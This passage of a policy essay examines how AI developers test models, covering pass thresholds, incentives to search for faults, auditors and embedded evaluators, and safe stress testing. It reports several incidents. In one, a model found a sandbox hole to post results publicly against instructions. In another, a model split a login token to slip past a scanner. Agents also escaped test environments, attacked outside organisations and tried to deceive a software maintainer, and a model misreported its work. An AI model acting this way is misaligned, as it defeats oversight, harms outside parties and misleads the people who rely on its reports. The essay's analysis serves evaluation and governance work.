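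The reply is that if no law sets a limit, developers decide how dangerous their own models may be, and they earn nothing from a model they hold back. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, it says the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to verify their claims, including their evaluation results. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but the companies' policies support their point, because outsiders can't hold a developer to a threshold defined only by the word "severe".

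The objection is strongest against a number written into law and much weaker against a requirement that developers commit to their own number before they test. Heron's developer could register its limit of twelve, the number of attempts and the scoring rule with the AI Office, as drug companies fix their endpoints before unblinding. If twelve were a poor choice, outsiders could say so before anyone knew the score. The developer could still change the limit for later models.

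A developer could still register a very lenient limit, such as thirty out of forty. The AI Office could respond by comparing companies' limits and asking any outlier to explain its choice, or by testing the model under Article 92. For that testing, the Office would need capable testers of its own, which the open letter also asks for.

An imperfect limit is easier to defend as a trigger for precautions than as proof that a model is safe, because the harm from a mistake depends on how the limit is used. If crossing twelve only means extra filters for some requests, a limit that turns out to be too strict annoys some customers. The mistake could be far worse if twelve is too lenient and a lower score ends all further scrutiny of the model.

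The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Which tests it requires | Pass mark | Open-ended testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | Not named, but adversarial testing is compulsory |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | Tests for each systemic risk, usually by outside evaluators too | Measurable tiers that the company sets | Compulsory, with no minimum effort |
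| Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Tests against the company's own capability thresholds | The company's own, often in words | Common in practice; across twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found few firm commitments to look for unknown risks |
| METR's sample policy | Tests against thresholds, by the company and outside evaluators | The developer's own, with examples in words | A chapter of its own |
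| California's SB 53 | No particular test; the company must publish a policy and follow it | The company's own | Optional |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers take part voluntarily | None | A regular part of its work |

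## What should follow from an exploratory finding

When Heron's testers reported the stray password, they created a problem for their employer. If every such report delays a release or brings a fine, the company will search less next time, but if reports have no consequences, it will release models with faults it knows about.

An organisation can also deliberately avoid learning about problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's governance of nuclear power before Fukushima, which encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though operators followed the formal procedures.

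### When searching stops paying

Some invented numbers show how a penalty can discourage a search. Suppose a search costs Heron's developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault. Repairing the fault before release rather than afterwards saves the company $10 million. The search is worth 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million on average, which is more than it costs.

Now suppose a regulator charges the company $6 million for each fault it finds. Finding a fault is then worth only $4 million, so the search is worth $0.8 million on average, which is less than it costs, and the company saves money by not looking. Any penalty above $5 million has this effect. A delayed release can cost as much as a fine, so it can also discourage the search.

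| Situation | Value to the company of finding the fault | Average value of the search | Does a $1 million search pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $6 million penalty per finding | $4 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Same penalty, but the company repairs the fault secretly | $10 million | $2 million | Yes, but nobody else learns of the fault |
| No penalty, but outsiders bear 60% of the harm | $4 million | $0.8 million | No |

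The last row shows that abolishing penalties for what a company finds isn't enough. A company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes still has too little reason to search.

Courts can correct part of this by making companies pay for harm they should have prevented. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932, in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A court could reason the same way about a developer that saved $1 million by not searching. But courts act after the harm, and it may be hard to prove that a search would have found the fault.

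### Paying for effort instead of results

A regulator can require developers to search for weaknesses without requiring any particular result. Attack exercises at large banks work this way. They uncover weaknesses, although many firms still get basic precautions wrong after more than ten years of these exercises.

The requirement can fail if findings still carry a penalty. Suppose Heron's developer can satisfy it with a cursory search that costs $0.2 million and finds the fault 2% of the time. With the $6 million penalty, the company loses an average of $0.12 million on the cursory search and $0.2 million on the careful one, so it chooses the cursory search. Without the penalty, it would choose the careful search, because it would gain an average of $1 million from that search and only break even on the cursory one.

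Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) proposes a way to measure and reward the effort put into testing models that a developer's staff use internally. It borrows from bank regulation, where riskier assets require more capital. A model with too little testing would need a larger "buffer", meaning tighter restrictions on what the model may do.

He multiplies each group's testing hours by one weight for the testers' independence and another for their access to the model, then adds up the results. His example concerns an invented model:

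| Testers | Access | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | Full, including the model's internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside red team | Can train the model further | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | Can only send it queries, with a raised limit | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | | 1,680 | | | 588 |

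The model falls short of the required 1,000 weighted hours of independent testing. It also scores too low on a separate measure of how consistently it behaves safely. The developer has to isolate the model more strictly, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The developer also has to commission more independent testing, which adds to the weighted hours.

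The weights give the developer a reason to open the model to outsiders. The institute would need another 1,030 hours to close the gap with its current limited access, but only 364 with full access, because both the new hours and its existing 80 would count for more. In the invented calculation about Heron, the company would search despite the $6 million penalty if searching also lifted restrictions that cost it more than $0.2 million.

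But hours are a poor measure of how thorough a search was. Mehta also wants to weight them by the testers' ability, but his formula has no term for it. Six people with no hacking experience would give Heron's developer as many weighted hours as six experts. It is also unclear how many hours to count for a program that runs thousands of conversations overnight. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and he calls gaming of the metrics the most structurally important way the scheme could fail. He suggests standard scoring rules, outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

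His weights and limits are illustrative, and he hasn't tested the scheme on a real developer. A minimum number of hours could still stop a company from doing almost no testing. A regulator could make the hours more meaningful by planting faults in a copy of the model and giving full credit only to teams that find most of them.

### Concealment and the people who report

A regulator has to make concealing a fault expensive and reporting one cheap. If Heron's developer faces a $6 million charge for a fault it reports and has a 10% chance of getting caught when it hides one, the fine for hiding must exceed $60 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. If the fine is that large but the $6 million charge remains, the company goes back to not searching at all.

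Such penalties can work slowly. In 2014, US regulators fined General Motors $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. The company paid another $900 million the next year to settle a criminal case. By then the switch had killed many people, and some of the company's engineers had known of the problem for about a decade.

Mehta proposes estimating how much damage a model could do as a range and basing the restrictions on the upper end, so nobody has to prove that anyone hid anything. The hypothetical developer has disclosed only part of what its model can access, so the range is wide. The upper end puts the model in the strictest tier, although the central estimate would put it lower. The developer can narrow the range by disclosing more.

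Individual testers need protection too, because they can lose their jobs or face legal threats for reporting what a company would prefer to keep quiet. METR includes protection against retaliation in its sample policy. Outside researchers also risk breaking a model's terms of use when they try to make it misbehave. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Any protection also needs limits, so that it doesn't cover someone who attacks a hospital and claims it was a test.

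Aviation has a long-running model for confidential reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The regulator first ran the scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year because people were reluctant to report to the body that could punish them.

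NASA has since received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report when they trust the recipient. The number is much weaker evidence of how many accidents the scheme prevents, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. The reports don't show how common a hazard is either, because people choose what to send.

An AI version would need some changes. Pilots usually report something they did or saw, whereas Heron's testers would be reporting on their employer's product. Removing the testers' names may not hide the source if only three companies have a model like Heron. Mehta proposes that testers inside and outside companies send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialists who can act on them. He also wants a law limiting what the government may do with the information. The US agencies he suggests for the role have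 no power to require such reports, so he would begin with a voluntary trial.

### Findings that stop everything

The developer should respond to most findings in writing by a deadline. It might repair the fault, restrict the model, or explain why it accepts the risk. Heron's developer could release the model without access to servers while its engineers work on the password problem.

A few findings are too dangerous to leave to this process. The developer can list them in advance, ideally as events that people can recognise without arguing about severity, such as a model reaching a real computer outside its test environment or disabling its own monitoring. The list would not include Heron's login on a practice server.

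The list has to be short for the same reason that penalties have to be low. Suppose halting a release costs Heron's developer $30 million. Searching for faults is financially worthwhile only if the average finding costs the company less than $5 million, so fewer than one finding in six can trigger a halt. If one in three did, the average cost would be $10 million and the company would gain nothing from finding a fault.

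OpenAI has a rule of this sort for training and testing, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

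On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to that alarm, staff acted about two hours late.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. It also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes the shutdown itself faster, but people still have to decide to order it.

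### From a finding to a requirement

A finding can also change the checks that later models must pass. Heron's developer has already reproduced the unauthorised login. Once it has records of customers' jobs, it could estimate how often the same situation arises in ordinary use. If the fault is rare and does little harm, the company can repair it without adding a requirement. Turning every finding into a requirement would produce a long list of checks, each of which would cost money and raise false alarms.

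If the fault warrants a requirement, testers have to build a fixed test for it. They might hide passwords in emails, shared notes and old backups as well as log files. They also have to decide whether Heron fails when it reads a password, when it tries one or only when it logs in.

The company then runs the test for a while without attaching consequences to the results. This trial can reveal that some tasks are faulty or that every model gets the same score. It also shows what limit would be realistic, though a company that sees the scores first will be tempted to choose a limit that its current models meet. An outside body could propose the limit instead.

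Finally, whoever sets the requirement announces the method, the limit and a starting date. Engineers need enough notice to deal with the whole problem and not just the published examples.

US car insurers took about three years to get from crash records to their small-overlap test, and US regulators took eight years to turn the lessons of Fukushima into a general rule. AI developers release new models every few months, so they can't wait that long. The company should also repair Heron's fault now, without waiting to decide what it will require of Heron's successors.

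### How one risk became a condition at OpenAI

OpenAI has moved one risk, that models will get around limits on what they may do, most of the way through this process. In April 2025, its Preparedness Framework listed "undermining safeguards" as a research category, and research categories have no thresholds. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk assessments to some internal uses of models because the models might circumvent oversight.

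OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Staff were trying out a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest rules asked for them to be posted publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted the results to GitHub.

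In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token to look for other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

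This sequence is sensible, but there is little evidence that it worked. OpenAI gave no failure rates, and it tested the safeguards on the same kinds of incident that had inspired them. The month it published its report, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

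In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. So within about nineteen months the risk went from a topic for study to a condition of release. But OpenAI skipped the trial period. It also hasn't published a limit that a model must meet, so outsiders can't tell how strict the requirement is.

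### Did a rule or a judgement stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, announced in late September 2026, shows how such a condition works in practice. The company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them.

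Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. She gave no number for that bar in the published reports, and OpenAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for this kind of behaviour. The decision therefore looks like a judgement of test results against a general standard. OpenAI may have used a fixed limit internally, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

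OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for behaviour that had no stated threshold, but it released models that had crossed one, with restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards but didn't prevent a release that month. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had released another model at that level to a small group of vetted customers.

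This supports the use of judgement, because a company that followed only its written thresholds might have released the model. The delay may also have suited OpenAI's public image, since its chief executive had called for slower AI development that same month, but the company made a real sacrifice by giving up a planned launch in its main products.

When OpenAI decides to release the model or its successor, outsiders won't know whether the model has improved or the company has lowered its standard. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that a persistent model is more likely to overstep its instructions. A company under pressure to sell more useful models could accept more overstepping next time in return for that persistence. OpenAI could prevent the suspicion that it had lowered its standard by publishing a fixed set of tasks and the highest acceptable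 rate of unauthorised actions before it tests the next version.

### Relabelling bad results

If exploratory findings carry lighter consequences than failed checks, a developer has a reason to call its failures exploratory. If Heron solved thirteen of the forty exercises, for example, its developer might describe the run as a preliminary look at the model's hacking skills. Companies do choose their words with such consequences in mind. In the years before the ignition-switch scandal, General Motors trained staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

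Pre-specification prevents the crudest version of this, because the developer has to register a test as a check before running it and then report every registered result. But the developer could still run the forty exercises privately, see the thirteen, and then register an easier test. To catch that, an auditor would need records of all the runs, including those the developer calls practice.

A test's label should also matter less when a result is dangerous. The developer should have to respond whatever it calls the test, as with side effects in a drug trial. If Heron's developer has to add safeguards after thirteen solved exercises under either label, it gains little by changing the label.

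Outside assessors who work inside the company can make relabelling results even harder. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. It will help against relabelling only if the assessors see results before the company decides how to label them.

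### Does a safety case make the division pointless?

Some safety engineers would object that sorting tests into two kinds is artificial. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People who write safety cases use all the evidence they have, so a failure that six testers found by exploring belongs in the same document as a score on forty exercises. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 as part of its stricter process.

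A single decision should draw on both required threshold checks and open-ended stress tests, but the writers of a safety case still need to know how each result came about, because that determines which claims the result supports. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to belief in a claim, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim.

Suppose the safety case includes the claim that Heron doesn't use administrators' passwords from log files. The check of 300 ordinary repair jobs would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one job in 100,000, so a clean result there barely supports the claim. A clean run of 60 jobs that each have such a password in a log file is much better evidence. That result would be about 22 times as likely if the fault were gone as if Heron still misused the password in 5% of such jobs.

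Bloomfield and Rushby also include unwelcome findings in the argument. They call a recorded doubt a *defeater*. Anyone can attach one to any part of the case, and the case's writers must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. The password incident would be a defeater to the claim that Heron respects its permissions. The developer could refute it by repairing Heron and running the 60 jobs, or it could accept the risk and name the manager responsible for that decision. It couldn't omit the incident just because Heron had passed its only binding test.

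A safety case depends on the honesty of the people who write and review it. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and they think that red teaming and random testing of AI models currently give very low confidence. METR notes that methods for building and criticising safety cases are still limited, especially for models that might work against their developers. A company that wants to release Heron can always write a persuasive argument for doing so. A threshold check with a limit fixed in advance is therefore useful in the safety case, because the writers can't adjust that part of the argument once they know the score.

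## Who runs the tests, and how to run them safely

A limit fixed in advance protects a safety case only if the tester reports the score honestly. Heron's developer ran the forty hacking exercises itself, and it would have had to pay for stronger safeguards if Heron had solved five more. It could instead have hired an auditor, asked a government institute to run the exercises, or opened the model to independent researchers.

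### Four possible testers

The developer's own staff know how they trained Heron, can test it for months and can examine its internals. This makes them good at searching for failures, but they benefit if Heron passes a threshold check. An outside auditor can check their reported results by rerunning only part of the test. Suppose Heron had solved twelve exercises and the company had recorded five of them as unsolved. An auditor who reran ten exercises chosen at random would include at least one of the five about 78% of the time. Heron's results vary from run to run, so one mismatch would prove little, but it would give the auditor a reason to ask for the original records.

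A paid auditor can run the same check the same way at several companies, which makes the results comparable. However, each company chooses its own auditor and can replace it the next year.

A government institute doesn't need the company's money, and its testers can be very good. Anthropic credits the American and British institutes with materially improving the security of its systems. But where developers give access voluntarily, as in Britain, an institute that embarrasses a developer may find it harder to get access to that developer's next model.

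Independent researchers bring the widest range of ideas and are the freest to publish. Most can test only the released product, whose filters hide part of what the model can do, so they would struggle to run a check before release.

Independent testing matters more when testers find no failures or report a score just under the limit, because those results are only as reliable as the testers' motivation to find problems. A failure that other people can reproduce is convincing no matter who found it. A developer can therefore do much of the searching itself, as long as outsiders search too, but it shouldn't be the only one to vouch for a clean result.

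### What testers need to see

Outside testers often get too little access to do either threshold checks or stress tests well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three aspects: the model, information about it, and time.

*Model access* ranges from "black-box", in which testers send requests and read the output, to "white-box", in which they can examine and change everything inside the model. In between, "grey-box" testers might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or train it further on their own data. Suppose Heron gives one particular harmful answer once in a thousand tries. A black-box tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, but has to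 think of the answer first.

*Information* covers the training data, the tools and instructions the model will have when deployed, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can share each of these in detail or only in outline. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is less informative than seeing the results.

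*Time* is often short. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 working days for most tests, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong.

| Aspect of access | Threshold check | Open-ended stress test |
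|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings planned for release; to rule out an ability, also a version that doesn't refuse and permission to train it further | The same, plus the model's internals and freedom to build new situations |
| Information | What the training data contained and how the company scored earlier runs | Records of past misbehaviour, known weak points and conversations with staff |
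| Time | Enough for the planned trials and a repeat | Several weeks, with more if something turns up |

For a threshold check, testing the right version of the model matters most. A week can be enough if the exercises and software are ready. For a stress test, time usually matters most, followed by information about where to look. Heron's testers found the password failure without seeing inside the model, but they needed nine days.

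Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. The lowest might suit a minor update, and they suggest the highest for cases such as a large jump in ability or a release that depends on the test results. The highest level is right for checks that rule out an ability, because weak access leads to false passes.

Deeper and longer access has drawbacks. A developer may retrain its model during a 20-day test, in which case the results describe a version it won't release. Outside testers can also leak secrets. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

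### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Outsiders who have access only to one model can't see how the company uses the test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

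The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best that companies get today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Nobody yet knows how to do the work the top two levels require.

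They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, if Heron's developer connected the model to a new tool, the old result might no longer count.

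Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. But two of METR's reviews show why a tester's terms with the company matter. METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. To publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Readers can't check whether OpenAI changed anything important.

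### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that calls for working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that such work has no uniform rules.

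Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

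Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give orders, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

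Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do excellent technical work, but it has more to lose than METR does from a finding Anthropic doesn't like.

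OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. They are narrower, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- Apollo Research has six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
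- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The blogger welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. The lack of a compliance review matters most for threshold checks. The four projects are mainly searches and reviews of methods, so an outsider would still have to take OpenAI's word that it applied its own limits.

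Staff also need to feel free to talk to the assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, other employees may now tell assessors less than their contracts allow.

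### When a test harms outsiders

A stress test can cause harm. Testers may remove a model's safeguards, give it a very hard task and run it thousands of times. If anything connects the test to the outside world, the model can target people who never agreed to take part.

Three cases of this became public in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

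That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The test environment belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, and had internet access that neither company knew about.

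In the third case, the British institute AISI had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

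Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. The figures show that Mythos 5 could take such actions, but they don't reliably show how often it would.

No single precaution would have prevented all three incidents, because OpenAI's environment was sealed but had an unknown flaw, Anthropic's was open by mistake, and AISI's was open by choice.

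### Conditions for running a stress test

Somebody senior should authorise each test in writing, and the model should have access only to systems whose owners have agreed. The authorisation also has to expire. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify such access each time.

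Testers also need to tell the model its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. It asks them to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Such an instruction is only a partial safeguard, since in AISI's simulations GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked despite being given one.

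Someone who didn't build the test environment should check that it is closed. Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other had checked. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. This might reveal a flaw like the one OpenAI's models used, which checking the settings would not find.

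Tests have to be monitored while they run. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of its evaluation records afterwards. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six harmful ones. The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. AISI was faster, but its agents had been active for up to three days before general security monitoring raised an alarm.

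A monitor that only alerts people may be too slow, because an agent can do a lot while somebody reads the message. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The whole programme also needs a stopping rule, so that one confirmed escape halts all similar tests until staff understand the cause. AISI ended every run within about an hour of its alarm. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that models in training at OpenAI had already gained unauthorised internet access two months before the company's disclosure. The group is critical of OpenAI, but if its account is right, a stopping rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

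Testers should also stop a run if the task turns out to be impossible. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some of its agents broke rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Finally, testers have to tell the people affected, who may not know anything happened. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, after a weekend. The two it reached had noticed nothing. A testing plan should name who notifies those affected and set a deadline, preferably under a day, because stolen passwords can be used until someone changes them.

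### What the precautions cost

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. Internal tests resumed fairly soon. Outside tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, after a suspension of at most 39 days. Anthropic gives no estimate of what it failed to learn during that time. Outside testers sometimes get only a week with a new model, so a suspension that long could prevent them from testing a model at all before its release.

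How much a delay matters depends on the type of test. Heron's developer could keep a copy of the model and run the forty exercises five weeks late with the same result. A late search can find the same failures, but by then the engineers may have built the next version on top of them. Anthropic reduced this problem by also pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports both decisions for Fortune.

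The pause was still justified, because Anthropic couldn't reasonably keep running tests that might reach strangers' computers. Better isolation in the spring would have been much less disruptive than the pause.

Permanent precautions also affect the results. An agent without internet access can't download ordinary hacking tools, so its score may understate what a criminal could do with the same model. Stating the limits clearly can hide the behaviour testers want to study, as it largely did with Astra. Testers can simulate the outside world instead, but the model may notice the simulation. For the most dangerous behaviour, a somewhat artificial result is better than a realistic one that harms someone outside the test.

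### Should one team run both kinds of test?

People who have spent weeks making a model fail know best what a fixed test should include. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal that its models would behave as badly as they did in the incidents. It has since added tests of that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The people who studied the incidents were best placed to write those tests. Skilled testers are also scarce, so if a company splits them into two isolated groups, both may be weak.

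But testers usually also help engineers repair what they find. If Heron's six testers also wrote the final check, they would know that it uses passwords hidden in old backups, and might mention backups when they advised on retraining. The retraining could then fit the check too closely, even if nobody cheated.

Readers of a test report need to know which tests were built after the model was trained. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its system card for GPT-6 Astra to identify the alignment tests it had built after training, and to explain how another test was related to the training and the Hugging Face incident. The correction was useful, but it would have been more useful on the day of release.

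The company can have the searchers tell the people who write the check everything they find, while keeping the chosen tasks secret from the searchers and the engineers. The people who write the check should also report to a manager who isn't responsible for the release date. METR has a stricter barrier at Anthropic, where even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

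A developer too small for two teams could pay an outside tester to write the final tasks and keep them secret. Its own staff could then keep looking for failures and fixing them without knowing what the check contains.
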